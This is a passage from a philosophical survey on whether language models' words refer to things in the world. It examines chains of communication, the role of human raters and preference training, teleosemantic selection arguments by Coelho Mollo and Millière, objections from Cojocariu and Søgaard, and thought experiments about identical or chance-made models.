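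The claim about vectors holds only for the first step of processing. As the network processes a passage, it combines each token's vector with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" in a passage about caves ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a passage about cricket. Surrounding words also narrow down the sense of most sentences, whether or not anyone reads the text. If a model wrote a sentence about a bat in a window without any context, the sentence might have no definite sense. That would make some of the model's words indeterminate, but it wouldn't make all of them meaningless.

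Their more general argument, which does not depend on ambiguity, is that any string of characters could mean anything. A string in English means what it does because of conventions, and a speaker has to latch on to those conventions through her beliefs and intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that we should not ask more of models than of children, who refer to things successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. A child needs at most an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have even that intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that getting a word from a community is too weak a form of deference, citing Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

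Koch and his critics therefore disagree about why Kripke's condition matters. If the intention matters only because it keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, any mechanism that does this reliably should be enough. A trained parrot is a possible counterexample. It repeats "Napoleon" faithfully and has no intention of applying the name to anything else, but few people would say that it refers to the emperor. Koch could reasonably answer that the parrot only reproduces a sound, whereas a model uses the name in new sentences much as people do. But on this answer, the model refers because of its wider competence with language, not because of faithful copying alone. Critics could then ask whether that competence is enough without intentions, which was their original question.

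### Words without a baptism

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that externalists have mostly discussed names and words for natural kinds. In their view, the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts rather than to an object that somebody once named. "Here", "now" and "us" depend on who is speaking, where and when, and a model has no location for "here" to pick out. Koch's paradigm terms widen the class of words that externalists can handle, but they don't help with "here".

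Baggio and Murphy also doubt that the units a model processes have histories. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and speakers never passed "lessness" to one another. This seems a minor difficulty, since the word that the pieces spell does have a history. A typist also produces words in pieces that mean nothing separately.

Baggio and Murphy's main disagreement with externalists is more basic, since they hold that only people refer, not words. On their view, Luke's message seems to be about Peano because its words prompt readers to draw inferences about Peano from their own internal models of the world. The message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, but the reader suspects an intention behind the message. If Baggio and Murphy are right, the inheritance reply fails as it stands, because raters' words would have no reference to pass on.

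They still want to be able to call a model's statements false. If "Peano" in a computer-written biography refers to nobody, no claim in the biography is wrong except under some reader's interpretation, which would make it hard to hold such texts to account. They propose that an output can be about a subject without referring to it. A model's summary of physics papers is about electrons if the same sentences would have been about electrons had a person written them. This weaker relation doesn't require raters either, because it depends only on what the sentences would mean if people used them.

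An externalist can grant much of this and still hold that the argument works for names. The question of whether words or people refer arises for raters and models alike, so it gives no reason to think that "Canberra" refers less successfully in a model's output than in a newspaper, unless the journalist supplies something that the model's developers and corpus cannot. Baggio and Murphy think she does, because she has intentions and a mind that connects language to the world.

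### What a rating could add to a chain

If externalists are right about names and a model can join a chain of communication, rater-written answers extend the chain in the same way as the rest of the corpus. On Kripke's theory, it doesn't matter that the rater is writing for a model, since a man who overhears "Feynman" in a market joins the chain even though nobody was talking to him. One more sentence makes no difference for a name that already appears in thousands of the model's training documents. When the corpus lacks a name, for instance because a company launched a product after pretraining ended, a rater's answer could provide the first link, but so could any ordinary text containing the name.

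In Kripke's picture, a speaker says a name and a hearer receives it. A rater who compares answers instead reads names that the model has already produced. If "Canberra" in the model's answer referred to nothing before she chose that answer, it is hard to see how her choice could pass reference to the model.

Evans's theory leaves more room for comparisons, because it concerns the sources of information about a name and not the handing over of the name. A rater who chooses Canberra over Sydney may do so because Canberra is the capital. The city's status then affects her belief, her belief affects her choice, and her choice affects what the model does with the name. That is a causal path from the city to the model, even though no word travels along it. But Evans's referent is the dominant source, and comparisons carry so little information that for almost any familiar name the corpus will remain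 the main source by an enormous margin. (Whether raters who are consistently wrong could shift a reference is a further question, which depends on evidence about their errors.)

Preference training also raises a problem for Koch that he does not discuss in detail. He relies on the fact that pretraining makes a model use words as people use them in the corpus. Preference training has a different aim, and it can favour answers that would be unlikely after pretraining alone. Koch acknowledges in a footnote that engineers could train a system to depart from human usage. A defender of his argument needs some reason to think that feedback doesn't change how models use names in this way.

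Two features of the training help preserve reference. The penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves most of its habits, including its use of names. Raters also read the answers as ordinary English. If the model began to use "Canberra" for a kind of fish, they would usually prefer an answer that didn't, so feedback would tend to correct the change. Neither feature guarantees that every word keeps its referent, but together they make it likely that reference survives if pretraining established it. This is enough by Koch's own standard, because a name that a speaker has already acquired keeps its referent unless something gives it a different use.

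Feedback weakens one step in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case. They describe training as prediction of tokens "from start to finish" and treat human feedback as a way of deciding which completion is correct. This describes training on rater-written answers well enough, but not preference training, which rewards whole answers. If models lacked communicative intentions only because they had learned to do nothing but predict, preference training would remove that obstacle. But learning to write answers that people prefer is still not the same as intending to use "Canberra" as those people do.

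### Learning to accept correction

Patrick Butlin, who accepts that chatbots can refer but not that plain language models can, appears to give feedback a larger role. Only one of the two parts of his argument concerns how speakers borrow meanings.

The first part concerns what a system is for. A plain language model's job is to continue text, which requires only information about words. A chatbot that advises patients has a job that involves rashes and headaches, so states that represent them are useful to it. This reasoning draws on a theory of selected functions, which needs its own assessment. The idea of a chain doesn't support the contrast, because both systems may get their words from the same writers.

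The second part describes three ways the chatbot could share human concepts without ever having had a headache. It could defer to others in the way Burge described. It could treat its own symbol and the public word "headache" as bound to refer to the same thing, much as a person does on first meeting an unfamiliar technical term. Or it could activate a symbol whenever a user reports a headache, so that the symbol tends to occur when users have headaches, as a gauge tracks a pressure that its owner cannot feel.

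All three routes run through conversation. The patient types "I have a headache", and the chatbot gets both the word and the information that the patient has a headache. None of the routes requires anyone to compare or score answers, so a chatbot that nobody had ever rated could follow them if it did its job well enough. Koch similarly suggests that if a user mentions a name and the chatbot repeats it, the chatbot might inherit the user's referent, though only for that conversation unless the developers later train on it. A user who writes that her dog Biscuit won't eat would in this way give the model a name for a particular dog. She would do so as a speaker, whether or not she also rated the reply.

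Ratings might matter most for deference. A speaker shows deference if she would change how she uses a word on learning that experts use it differently. Suppose a chatbot calls a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo", and the user explains that tattoos are permanent ink under the skin. If the chatbot then stops using the word for the drawing, it has shown some deference. Raters can strengthen this behaviour by preferring answers that accept such a correction to answers that insist on the mistake.

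They would probably be building on something the base model already does. People in the corpus often correct each other's words and then carry on with the corrected use. A base model that continues such a dialogue will often do the same, because that is the likely continuation. Preference training could make the behaviour more dependable and make it part of how the assistant responds in its own turn, instead of something one character in a transcript does.

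Whom the model defers to also matters. Burge's patient counts as talking about arthritis because the doctors' use of the word sets the standard for his, and that would still be true if a neighbour assured him that thighs can have arthritis. If raters reward agreement as such, a model will learn to defer to the neighbour as readily as to the doctor, and its use of "arthritis" will follow whoever spoke last. To produce the deference that Putnam and Burge had in mind, training has to reward accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones, which requires raters who can tell the two apart or who look up the answer.

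Even then, some philosophers will say that a disposition to accept correction is not an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions involve a thought about a thing that leads the speaker to use a word, and a model that changes its wording after an objection might have no such thought. Mandelkern and Linzen require only an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which is easier to satisfy. We would take a child's readiness to accept correction as good evidence of that intention. It is less clear whether the same behaviour is good evidence in a model, because training can reward it directly.

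### Reference through the designers

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects Koch's argument but still holds that names in ChatGPT's answers refer, though not through a chain of communication. He compares pretraining to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. The books express propositions, but their meaning plays no part in the count. In the same way, he argues, pretraining uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words, so the model doesn't join the chains that the posts belong to.

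Wheeler suggests that reference comes from the people who designed the system. His example is an automated e-mail from a bank. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, and the bank sends messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of the two men, although no employee had either in mind, because the bank and its customers share a standing intention that the name should refer to the customer concerned. Thermostats and printers are similar. A thermostat has no intentions, but it can display the true temperature because its makers designed it to. Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's words refer because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers and largely succeeded.

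The comparison with counting is not quite fair, because a count of "and" discards almost everything about the books, whereas pretraining preserves a great deal about how people use each name and which words appear with it. Wheeler also supports his account of training with ChatGPT's answers to his questions. He acknowledges that the system cannot observe its own workings and is repeating what its developers and others have published. Those publications can establish that training uses statistics about word sequences, but not the disputed claim that learning from statistics breaks a chain of reference.

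The bank's e-mail also seems to contain a chain of communication. Wheeler filled in a form, using "Samuel" to mean himself, and the bank's computer passed the name on. The bank's intentions may explain why the name kept its referent, but they didn't supply it. ChatGPT's designers likewise never had in mind most of the people and places it names. If their intentions secure the reference of "Canberra", they presumably do so by preserving a connection to the city that the people who wrote the corpus already had. Wheeler allows that those people matter. He thinks an accidental duplicate of the model, which nobody had trained on human writing, would not state truths.

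On his theory, if a model's words refer because its designers meant it to tell the truth, feedback is one way the designers carry out that aim, and the words of a base model built only to continue text may have a weaker claim to refer than an assistant's. But the intention belongs to the designers. If they replaced the raters with an automatic check against an encyclopedia, their intention would be the same and the model's words would refer just as well. It also wouldn't matter if a rater clicked through her comparisons without caring about the truth, so long as the system worked as planned.

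Theories that explain reference by chains of communication lead to a similar conclusion about raters. If a chain of uses is enough, a model can join it in pretraining, through the writing of millions of people, and raters mostly help keep its use of words close to everyone else's. If joining also requires an intention to use words as others do, raters' comparisons of the model's answers do not supply that intention. At most they train a habit of accepting correction, and philosophers who require the intention will want to know what explains the habit.

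## The argument from selection by raters

Kripke's condition is hard for a language model to meet because it concerns what a speaker intends. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, explains how a state can be about something without mentioning intentions. On these theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it gets that function from its history. Patrick Butlin used such a theory to argue that chatbots can refer and plain language models cannot. Coelho Mollo and Millière have made a fuller teleosemantic argument, in which raters do more than keep a model's use of words correct.

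### How a state gets its job

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's eye fire and cause it to shoot out its tongue. The frog will also strike at a small pellet flicked past it. Most people would call that a mistake, but explaining why takes some work. The pellet made the cells fire just as a fly would have. If their firing were about whatever caused it, then this time it would be about a pellet, and the frog would have made no mistake.

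Teleosemanticists explain the frog's mistake through its ancestors. They had cells that fired when flies went past, which helped them eat and leave descendants, and this is why frogs have such cells now. The function of the cells is to detect flies, just as the function of a heart is to pump blood, so cells that fire at a pellet have failed to perform their function. This explanation follows the selected-effects theory of function, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped to develop. On this theory, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait still exists. Millikan, Neander and, more recently, Nicholas Shea have used the idea to explain how brain states can represent things.

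Coelho Mollo and Millière think that theories of this kind mostly agree on what a state needs in order to represent a thing. It must carry information about the thing and have the function of carrying that information, and the system must use it, as the frog does when it strikes. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, but smoke has no function and represents nothing by itself. Learning can supply the function as well as evolution can, since a learner keeps the habits that worked. These theories can therefore apply to a machine that has no ancestors.

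Theorists still disagree about what the frog's state represents. Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan thinks it represents food, since only food benefited the frog's ancestors. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries of this sort misguided, because they see theories of representation as scientific theories meant to explain behaviour. The worry is harder to dismiss for language models, because a state that helps a model please raters might track either the facts or what raters believe.

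### From human text to a standard of truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of their paper in February 2026, nearly three years after the first preprint. The revised paper makes separate arguments about preference training and about pretraining.

The argument about preference training starts with the corpus. People write about the world, so facts about the world affect which words they write and in what order. "Veni, vidi, vici" keeps the order in which Caesar came, saw and conquered, and facts about Canberra affect which words people write near its name. A model that learns these patterns has states that carry information about Canberra, though it gets that information only through the writers. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to learning by testimony.

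Coelho Mollo and Millière then argue that training is a form of selection. It strengthens the internal states that lead to good outputs and weakens the others, so the states that remain are there because of what they did. The immediate function of these states is to predict the next token. Judged by that function, an error is just a wrong token, and nothing outside text matters. But a thing can have one function by performing another, as heart muscle moves blood by contracting. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which predict tokens may likewise have a further function, such as producing accurate descriptions, and whether a description is accurate depends on the world.

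Preference training can provide this further function. In their example, developers start with a model that already follows instructions, ask raters to rank pairs of answers only by which contains more truth and less falsehood, and then apply DPO to the rankings. The states that gain influence do so because they help the model say true things. They therefore have the function of carrying information about whatever the answers describe, and the words they help produce are also about the world.

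A toy language model can illustrate how the selection might work. Suppose that only two internal states influence which city it names as a capital. One adds to a city's score if the national government sits there, and the other does so if it is the country's most famous city. Both states acquired their information in pretraining and begin with equal influence. Raters compare three pairs of answers, and one DPO update then changes how much influence each state has. Every comparison has equal weight when DPO begins, so the effect of each can count as one unit.

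| Raters prefer | Change to the government state | Change to the fame state |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra to Sydney | +1 | −1 |
| Ottawa to Toronto | +1 | −1 |
| Paris to Lyon | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +3 | −1 |

The government state gains influence because it favoured the true answer every time. The fame state favoured the true answer only for France, and it loses influence overall. If the government state now largely determines the model's answers about capitals, it does so because it favoured the true ones, which is the kind of history that the selected-effects theory requires.

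Both states carried their information before any rater saw an answer. The three comparisons supplied at most three bits, too few to teach the model where any government sits but enough to give one of the states a function. So although ratings contain too little information for raters to teach a model what each of its words stands for, that limit doesn't undermine this argument.

The selected-effects theory gives no new function to a state that no comparison affects, since that state remains because nothing disturbed it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit of this kind, claiming the result only for domains in which preference training emphasised accuracy. The limit may not be very strict, however, because a model can use one state to answer many questions. The government state in the example would also favour Ankara over Istanbul, although no rater saw a question about Turkey.

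Actual raters, like InstructGPT's, seldom judge truth alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since advice helps only if it works and an answer is harmless only if it wouldn't cause harm. They think training on written instructions and answers could be enough for reference, because a model can't follow many instructions without getting things right. Including helpfulness and harmlessness extends the argument to real chatbots but also weakens it, because an answer can please a rater by being polite or well organised, and a state that makes answers polite is not about Canberra. The argument works best where raters chose between answers on accuracy.

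Their verdict on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, makes the boundary less clear. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gave its states functions that concern the world, because it rewarded only correct matches. But DPO rewards only favouring the answer that the rater chose. If her choice connects DPO to the facts because she chose the true answer, a caption might connect CLIP's training to the facts because its author described what the picture showed. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that their raters were told to judge truth, whereas nobody asked the people who posted pictures to describe them accurately. That difference concerns how closely a standard follows the facts, which is a matter of degree.

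The argument does not require the model to be accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model which sometimes invents facts can still have states with the function of tracking them, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood. When a preference-trained model names Sydney as Australia's capital, it fails by the standard that shaped it, and on this theory its answer is a false claim about Australia. What the states track when raters are mistaken is a separate question, because selection for truth requires raters to prefer true answers often enough to explain which states gained influence.

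### What prediction alone may select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument about pretraining. Text can express the same fact in many ways. One page calls Canberra the capital, another reports that the prime minister flew back there for a vote in parliament, and thousands more imply the same thing in other ways. A model could memorise all these wordings, but storing the fact and working out the wordings from it takes less space. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, so training favours the more compact solution. If an internal state survives training because it stands in for the fact, it may acquire the function of carrying information about the fact, even though training scores only next-token predictions.

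Their main evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported on Othello-GPT, a network they had trained only to predict moves in lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal states still encoded the current position. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that it represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed the internal state for one disc from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

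Altering the network's states matters because the theory requires a system to use the information it carries. If researchers had only read the position off the states, the network might have carried that information without using it, as smoke carries information about fire. But altering the states changed the predictions, so the network was evidently using the information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a game is an unusually favourable case. The rules determine exactly which moves are legal, and the moves so far determine where every disc is. Most text doesn't follow such rules, so they expect pretraining to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

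On this theory, feedback still adds something to pretraining, namely a standard by which the model can be wrong about the world and not just about a text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what each writer will say, mistakes included. If a web page in the corpus says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then "Sydney" is the correct prediction at that point in the page. States that track the facts help with prediction, because many writers get the facts right, but pretraining never counts the true answer as a success where the writer gave a false one. Raters who judge accuracy do, and they count "Sydney" as an error whoever might have written it. Feedback adds little in a domain like Othello, where being wrong about the text coincides with being wrong about the world.

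Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can provide some of this selection without raters. Given several colour words with their red, green and blue values, a model can often supply the values for a new colour word, though its accuracy depends on the colours. They propose that the examples select activations that suit the task, although no parameter changes. This stretches the idea of selection a long way, because the effect of the examples ends with the conversation.

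### Whether a small procedure can matter so much

In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that training on human feedback is a "relatively marginal procedure", which developers use to improve performance on particular tasks. He found it odd that this should separate systems with intentionality from systems without it, and argued that such training is not what makes language models impressive.

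Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he confuses how capable a system is with whether its states represent anything. Simple organisms can have states that represent their surroundings, and a complicated system might produce impressive results without representing anything. Feedback could contribute very little to a model's abilities and still change what counts as an error for it.

An example makes the reply easier to accept. Suppose a family keeps an old barometer on the wall as an ornament. It responds to air pressure, but nobody consults it. Then the family begins to plan walks by it and adjusts the needle whenever a reading misleads them. These slight adjustments hardly make the barometer more sensitive, but it now has a function, which it fails to perform if the needle sticks.

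Grindrod's point keeps some force in another form. On the selected-effects theory, what a state is for depends on what explains its being there. If a state was already doing most of what it does when pretraining ended, then its usefulness for predicting text explains most of its presence, and the comparisons explain only a little. It could have both functions, as a tongue serves for tasting and for speaking. But if feedback left the state untouched and had no part in keeping it, the state would have no function from feedback at all. How much preference training really changes inside a model is therefore relevant to the argument, even though a small change would be enough. (Because history decides the matter, the theory also implies that two models with identical parameters could differ in what their states are about.)

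The barometer also shows how little the theory requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their argument in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, a philosophy of mind site. A commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asked what separates a language model from an industrial controller, whose settings engineers also adjust until it works. On this theory there may be no difference in kind. Accepting Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion therefore commits a reader to less than "language models mean what they say" would suggest.

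### Someone else's contact with the world

The barometer has a job only because the family gave it one. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a similar complaint about language models. His objection directly challenges the idea that raters supply a function. Cojocariu is a master's student in analytic philosophy at the University of Bucharest, and the *Romanian Journal of Analytic Philosophy* published his article in May 2026. The article has less standing than Millikan's or Shea's work and has received little critical discussion so far. Parts of it depend on a framework of his own, but the objection can be separated from that framework.

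Cojocariu accepts that training is genuine selection and that raters bring standards such as factual accuracy to it. He objects that the rater, not the model, has contact with the world. If a frog's cells misfire, the same frog goes hungry, so the animal whose states have content is also the one tested against the world. Training shapes a language model, but the rater compares its answers with what she believes, and the model receives only a verdict on the text. In Cojocariu's view, the model's connection to the world is therefore borrowed from the rater, and teleosemantics explains content only where selection puts a system in contact with the things its states are about.

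He adds that a passing fly controls the frog's cells, which stop firing when it goes. Nothing about Canberra controls a model's states in this way. The city affected people who wrote text, and the text affected the model months or years ago. He makes the same point with a case in which settlers take a model trained on Earth to Mars.

Human learners show that relying on someone else's standard is not a problem in itself. A trainee radiologist marks what she takes to be fractures on X-ray images, and a senior colleague tells her which marks are right. She never sees the bones, and she relies on his knowledge of what fractures look like. Her habits of judgement survive if he approves of them. We would still say that her judgements are about fractures, even though the standard that shapes them is his.

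The trainee has some contact with the fractures, because she looks at images they helped to produce. A pupil who learns about uranium from a textbook has no contact with it. She writes an essay, and her teacher, who has probably never handled uranium either, corrects it. Her essay is still about uranium, so borrowing both the information and the standard does not prevent reference.

Cojocariu would say that the pupil is not in the model's position, because she has lived among things since birth and brings that experience to her chemistry lesson, while the model brings only more text. He holds that language responds to bodily needs, so a child learns "hot" from being burned as well as from her parents' corrections. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant in their post that a model's complete dependence on human mediation is a "substantial difference" from biological systems.

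But that defence changes the objection. The objection is now that the model has no contact of its own with anything, whether or not raters do the selecting. It is hard to see how the pupil's contact with other things connects her to uranium in particular. Handling spoons and stones does not make her word refer to uranium rather than thorium. Her textbook and her teacher do that, and a model has counterparts to both. Cojocariu believes that a creature needs contact with some things before it can represent anything at all, and he may be right. His support is an account of how children come to refer, in which they first have stable experiences of dogs, then attach a label, and only later learn to use "dog" in general statements. But the order in which children do this does not show that there is no other way to come to refer.

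He also compares language models to computer-generated pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the scene in great detail, he says, but does not refer to the cat, and a generated picture can look the same without any cat having been involved. This comparison seems too strong, since he grants that a real causal chain runs from fires, through the people who wrote about them, to the model. What people have written about Canberra traces back to a particular city, while the generated picture does not trace back to any particular cat.

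Cojocariu's most persuasive point concerns the evidence for teleosemantics. Philosophers developed and tested the theory on frogs, bees and bacteria, in which the source of the standard, the medium of selection and the system with something at stake were never separate. Its success in those cases is limited evidence that it works when the three are separate. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow that the best theory of content for artificial networks may differ substantially from the theories they used. Their conclusion therefore depends on extending the theory to a new kind of case. Cojocariu gives a reason for caution about the extension, but he doesn't show that it fails.

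### Natural selection as a source of meaning

Dennett's view that human thought has only derived intentionality challenges the idea that a borrowed function is second-rate. In the 1980s he argued for this view by describing someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, this person builds a robot that can move it, find energy for it and cope with unforeseen dangers. The robot will have to make its own plans over the centuries. On the traditional view, anything its states mean derives from its builder's purposes. Dennett pointed out that people are in a similar position, because natural selection shaped human bodies as devices for preserving genes. He argued that if the robot's meanings are merely derived, so are ours, and concluded that ours are derived.

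His argument answers the objection that a model's functions come from elsewhere, but not the objection that the model has no contact with things. The robot has sensors, moves about, and fails if it misjudges its surroundings.

Some newer systems are closer to the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that take in images and instructions and control a robot's movements, and whose training favours the states that lead to successful actions. They think a body is not enough. In an earlier system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps that a robot carried out, but the developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new functions. Even for Cojocariu, a model that learned from its own successes and failures in moving objects would be a harder case than a chatbot, although he doubts that training on large batches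 of recorded data amounts to an encounter with anything.

Natural selection also differs from a rater in having no beliefs or language. This matters to the inheritance reply because the frog had no meanings to inherit from natural selection, so its states acquired content for the first time. A rater does have meanings, but that alone doesn't show that the model inherits them.

### The rater's meanings or the model's own

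On the selection theory, the model does not receive reference from the raters. If a program that checked answers against an official register had replaced the raters in the capitals example, the same state would have gained influence and acquired the same function. The raters' understanding of "Canberra" explains why their choices followed the facts, but anything else that made the choices follow the facts would have had the same effect. A rater who understands the word perfectly but always picks the longer answer gives no state a function that concerns cities.

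In Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, language models do inherit some of their reference, but mainly from the corpus. They give a model's states the same status as human words, whose meaning is derived but needs no interpreter. The states depend for their meaning on the people whose writing carried the information. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026), a physicist who accepts much of their account, likewise argues that any reference in language models must be derivative, and traces it to the human dealings with the world that have shaped language. Rhee holds that training adds a stable numerical form for these inherited relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière say training adds a function, and preference training is their clearest source of it.

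So the model gains content under the raters' standard, but this content may not match what the raters had in mind. In the tiny example, raters were choosing capitals, but the state that gained influence responds to where the government sits. In Australia, Canada and France, the government sits in the capital. In the Netherlands, the capital is Amsterdam but the government sits in The Hague, so a comparison between those cities would have counted against the state. Without such a comparison, the state would go on standing in for the raters' idea of a capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more radical version of this possibility in their post. Because models are trained so differently from how humans learn, the contents of their states may be partly or even wholly "alien", dividing up the world in ways that suit prediction or reward but match no human concept.

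In a mismatch of this kind, the model's internal state and its word would be about different things. Teleosemantics gives content first to internal states, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a word has intrinsic meaning if states with content help to produce it. But if a state about seats of government leads the model to write that The Hague is the capital of the Netherlands, its readers will say that it has made a false claim about the capital, not a true claim about the seat of government in unusual words. They judge by what "capital" means in English, a meaning the model got from the people who wrote its corpus. Selection by raters could at most explain what the state behind the word is about.

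## Thought experiments: identical models, invented names and a changed world

On the selection theory, a thing's function depends on its history, so two models with identical parameters could differ in whether their words refer. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds this absurd and uses it to argue against the idea that feedback gives chatbots a reference that plain language models lack. Other writers have imagined models that arise by chance, models that coin names, and a model that people take to Mars. Such cases are useful because they change one thing at a time, but they rely on intuitions about unfamiliar situations, and some of those intuitions deserve more trust than others.

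### Five positions on whether models refer

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of semantics a model might have. Inferential semantics concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, for instance that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how text relates to the world. He finds that people have defended five positions on whether models have them.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Defenders |
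|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal organisation resembles the world's | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |

He argues for a sixth position, that base models and chatbots both refer, partly because of their internal organisation and partly because of their links to people. He expects internal organisation to matter more for colour words and chains of communication to matter more for proper names.

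His argument about identical models is aimed at position 5, which describes Butlin's view well and roughly fits the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, the version he cites. It doesn't fit their revised paper, which also gives pretraining a role. A reader who accepts the revised argument can allow that some base models refer.

### Feedback that changes nothing

Suppose developers put a base model, A, through training on human feedback. A already handles conversation so well that the training changes none of its parameters. The developers call the result B and release it as a chatbot. The two models differ only in their history. According to Søgaard, anyone who thinks only chatbots refer must say that B's words refer and A's do not.

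He then imagines that someone uploads both models to a site where researchers share them. Other people copy the files and then copy the copies. Soon there are many identical models, and only those descended from B refer. He adds that no one could test the claim that only chatbots refer, because in this setting a model counts as a chatbot only if it has the history that is supposed to make it refer.

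The selection theory does not obviously lead to this result, because feedback that changed none of B's states seems to have given none of them a function. The formulas for preference training support this objection. Their exact solution leaves a model unchanged only if every answer it might give to a request earns the same reward. The raters' judgements then favoured no answer over another, so they selected nothing, and A and B have the same functions.

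A selection theorist could still face a problem if the developers would have scrapped B had raters disliked it. In that case, B would exist and people would have copied it because its answers satisfied raters. That looks like selection among whole models, and it would give B a history that A lacks without changing any of B's parameters.

Butlin's view is also more open to objection, because he ties reference partly to what a system is for. If one company uses A to continue text and another uses B to advise patients, the two models serve different purposes. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a similar case. Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. They find it odd to conclude that only Team B's model produces meaningful text. They use the example against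 attempts to explain meaning by the creators' intentions, so it also counts against the account in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*.

### What every externalist accepts

According to Putnam's Twin Earth argument, two people can have the same brain states and refer to different things. Donald Davidson drew that conclusion explicitly in a passage that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes. In other cases, one of two identical things means something and the other means nothing, as with Luke's message and the ants' trail. Lederman and Mahowald say the same about a sentence that a visitor writes on a beach and identical marks that the wind makes.

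Søgaard has to accept something similar. If chains of communication fix the reference of proper names, as his sixth position allows, then two identical models could use "Canberra" for different cities after learning the name from different communities. So this drawback of letting history matter is not unique to the view he attacks.

The twins on Earth and Twin Earth have spent their lives among different liquids, but A and B learned from the same text, written by the same people, and their histories differ only in a procedure that left no trace. A theorist who explains reference by chains of communication has no difficulty here, because both models acquired names in pretraining. The copy argument is therefore strong against the claim that feedback makes the whole difference, but weak against externalism in general.

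Søgaard imagines two companies that train copies of the same model, one to be non-sexist and the other to be socialist, and happen to end up with identical models. He asks whether the same sentence would then mean different things in each. He expects externalists to reply that feedback counts only if it influences the model enough. In that case, he argues, there must be two models that differ in one parameter out of a billion, at the hundredth decimal place, and only one of them refers.

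Models store their parameters to only a few significant digits, so no actual pair could differ by so little. The puzzle remains for the smallest possible difference, but it affects many theories. He says that a model's picture of the world must cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts before it counts, and admits that there is "no principled cut-off". Most words that apply by degrees, such as "tall", have the same problem. A reasonable response is that reference can be more or less determinate and some models are borderline cases.

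The sentence would mean the same in English whether the non-sexist or the socialist model wrote it, because both learned the words from the same writers. Selection might still have given the states that produce those words different purposes in the two models. An externalist can accept this without saying that "Canberra" has changed its referent.

Søgaard also describes two models that learn from the same text but start from different random numbers. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one has connected "door" with slamming and the other has connected it with Benny. He thinks that the first understands better, and that a purely external theory cannot explain why. The example is persuasive about understanding, but it doesn't show that "door" refers in one model and not in the other, since Luke's poor grasp of the facts about Peano did not stop him from referring to Peano.

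### Duplicates made by chance

The best-known identical pair in this literature is Davidson and Swampman. Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body while he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks away and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Swampman has no past in which any state of his brain could have acquired a function, so the case is a standard objection to theories that explain content by history.

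Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to language models in a thought experiment called Swamp LLM. Developers train one model, M₁, in the usual way. A second model, M₂, is never trained, but its random starting parameters happen to match those of the trained M₁ exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that M₂'s words would not refer, because its states carry no information about anything and have no functions. Nothing would make one of its answers a success and another a failure. They add that even brief training would begin to supply the missing functions.

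In the Lucky Pre-Training thought experiment, the model M₂ learns from text as M₁ did but receives no instruction training or feedback. By luck, it ends up with the same parameters that M₁ has after all its training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that M₂'s words refer only to the extent that pretraining can make them refer. States that got their functions from feedback in M₁ lack those functions in M₂, although their numerical values are the same.

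The theories divide over these pairs as follows. (For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who require intentions, no model in the table refers.)

| Pair | Chains of communication | Selection, as revised | Internal organisation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both refer | Same verdict for both, if feedback selected nothing | Both refer |
| Swamp LLM | Only M₁ refers | Only M₁ refers | Both refer |
| Lucky Pre-Training | Both refer | M₁ refers more widely than M₂ | Both refer |

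Lucky Pre-Training isolates the role of feedback better than A and B do, because feedback did change M₁, and only the selection theory implies that this change affects reference.

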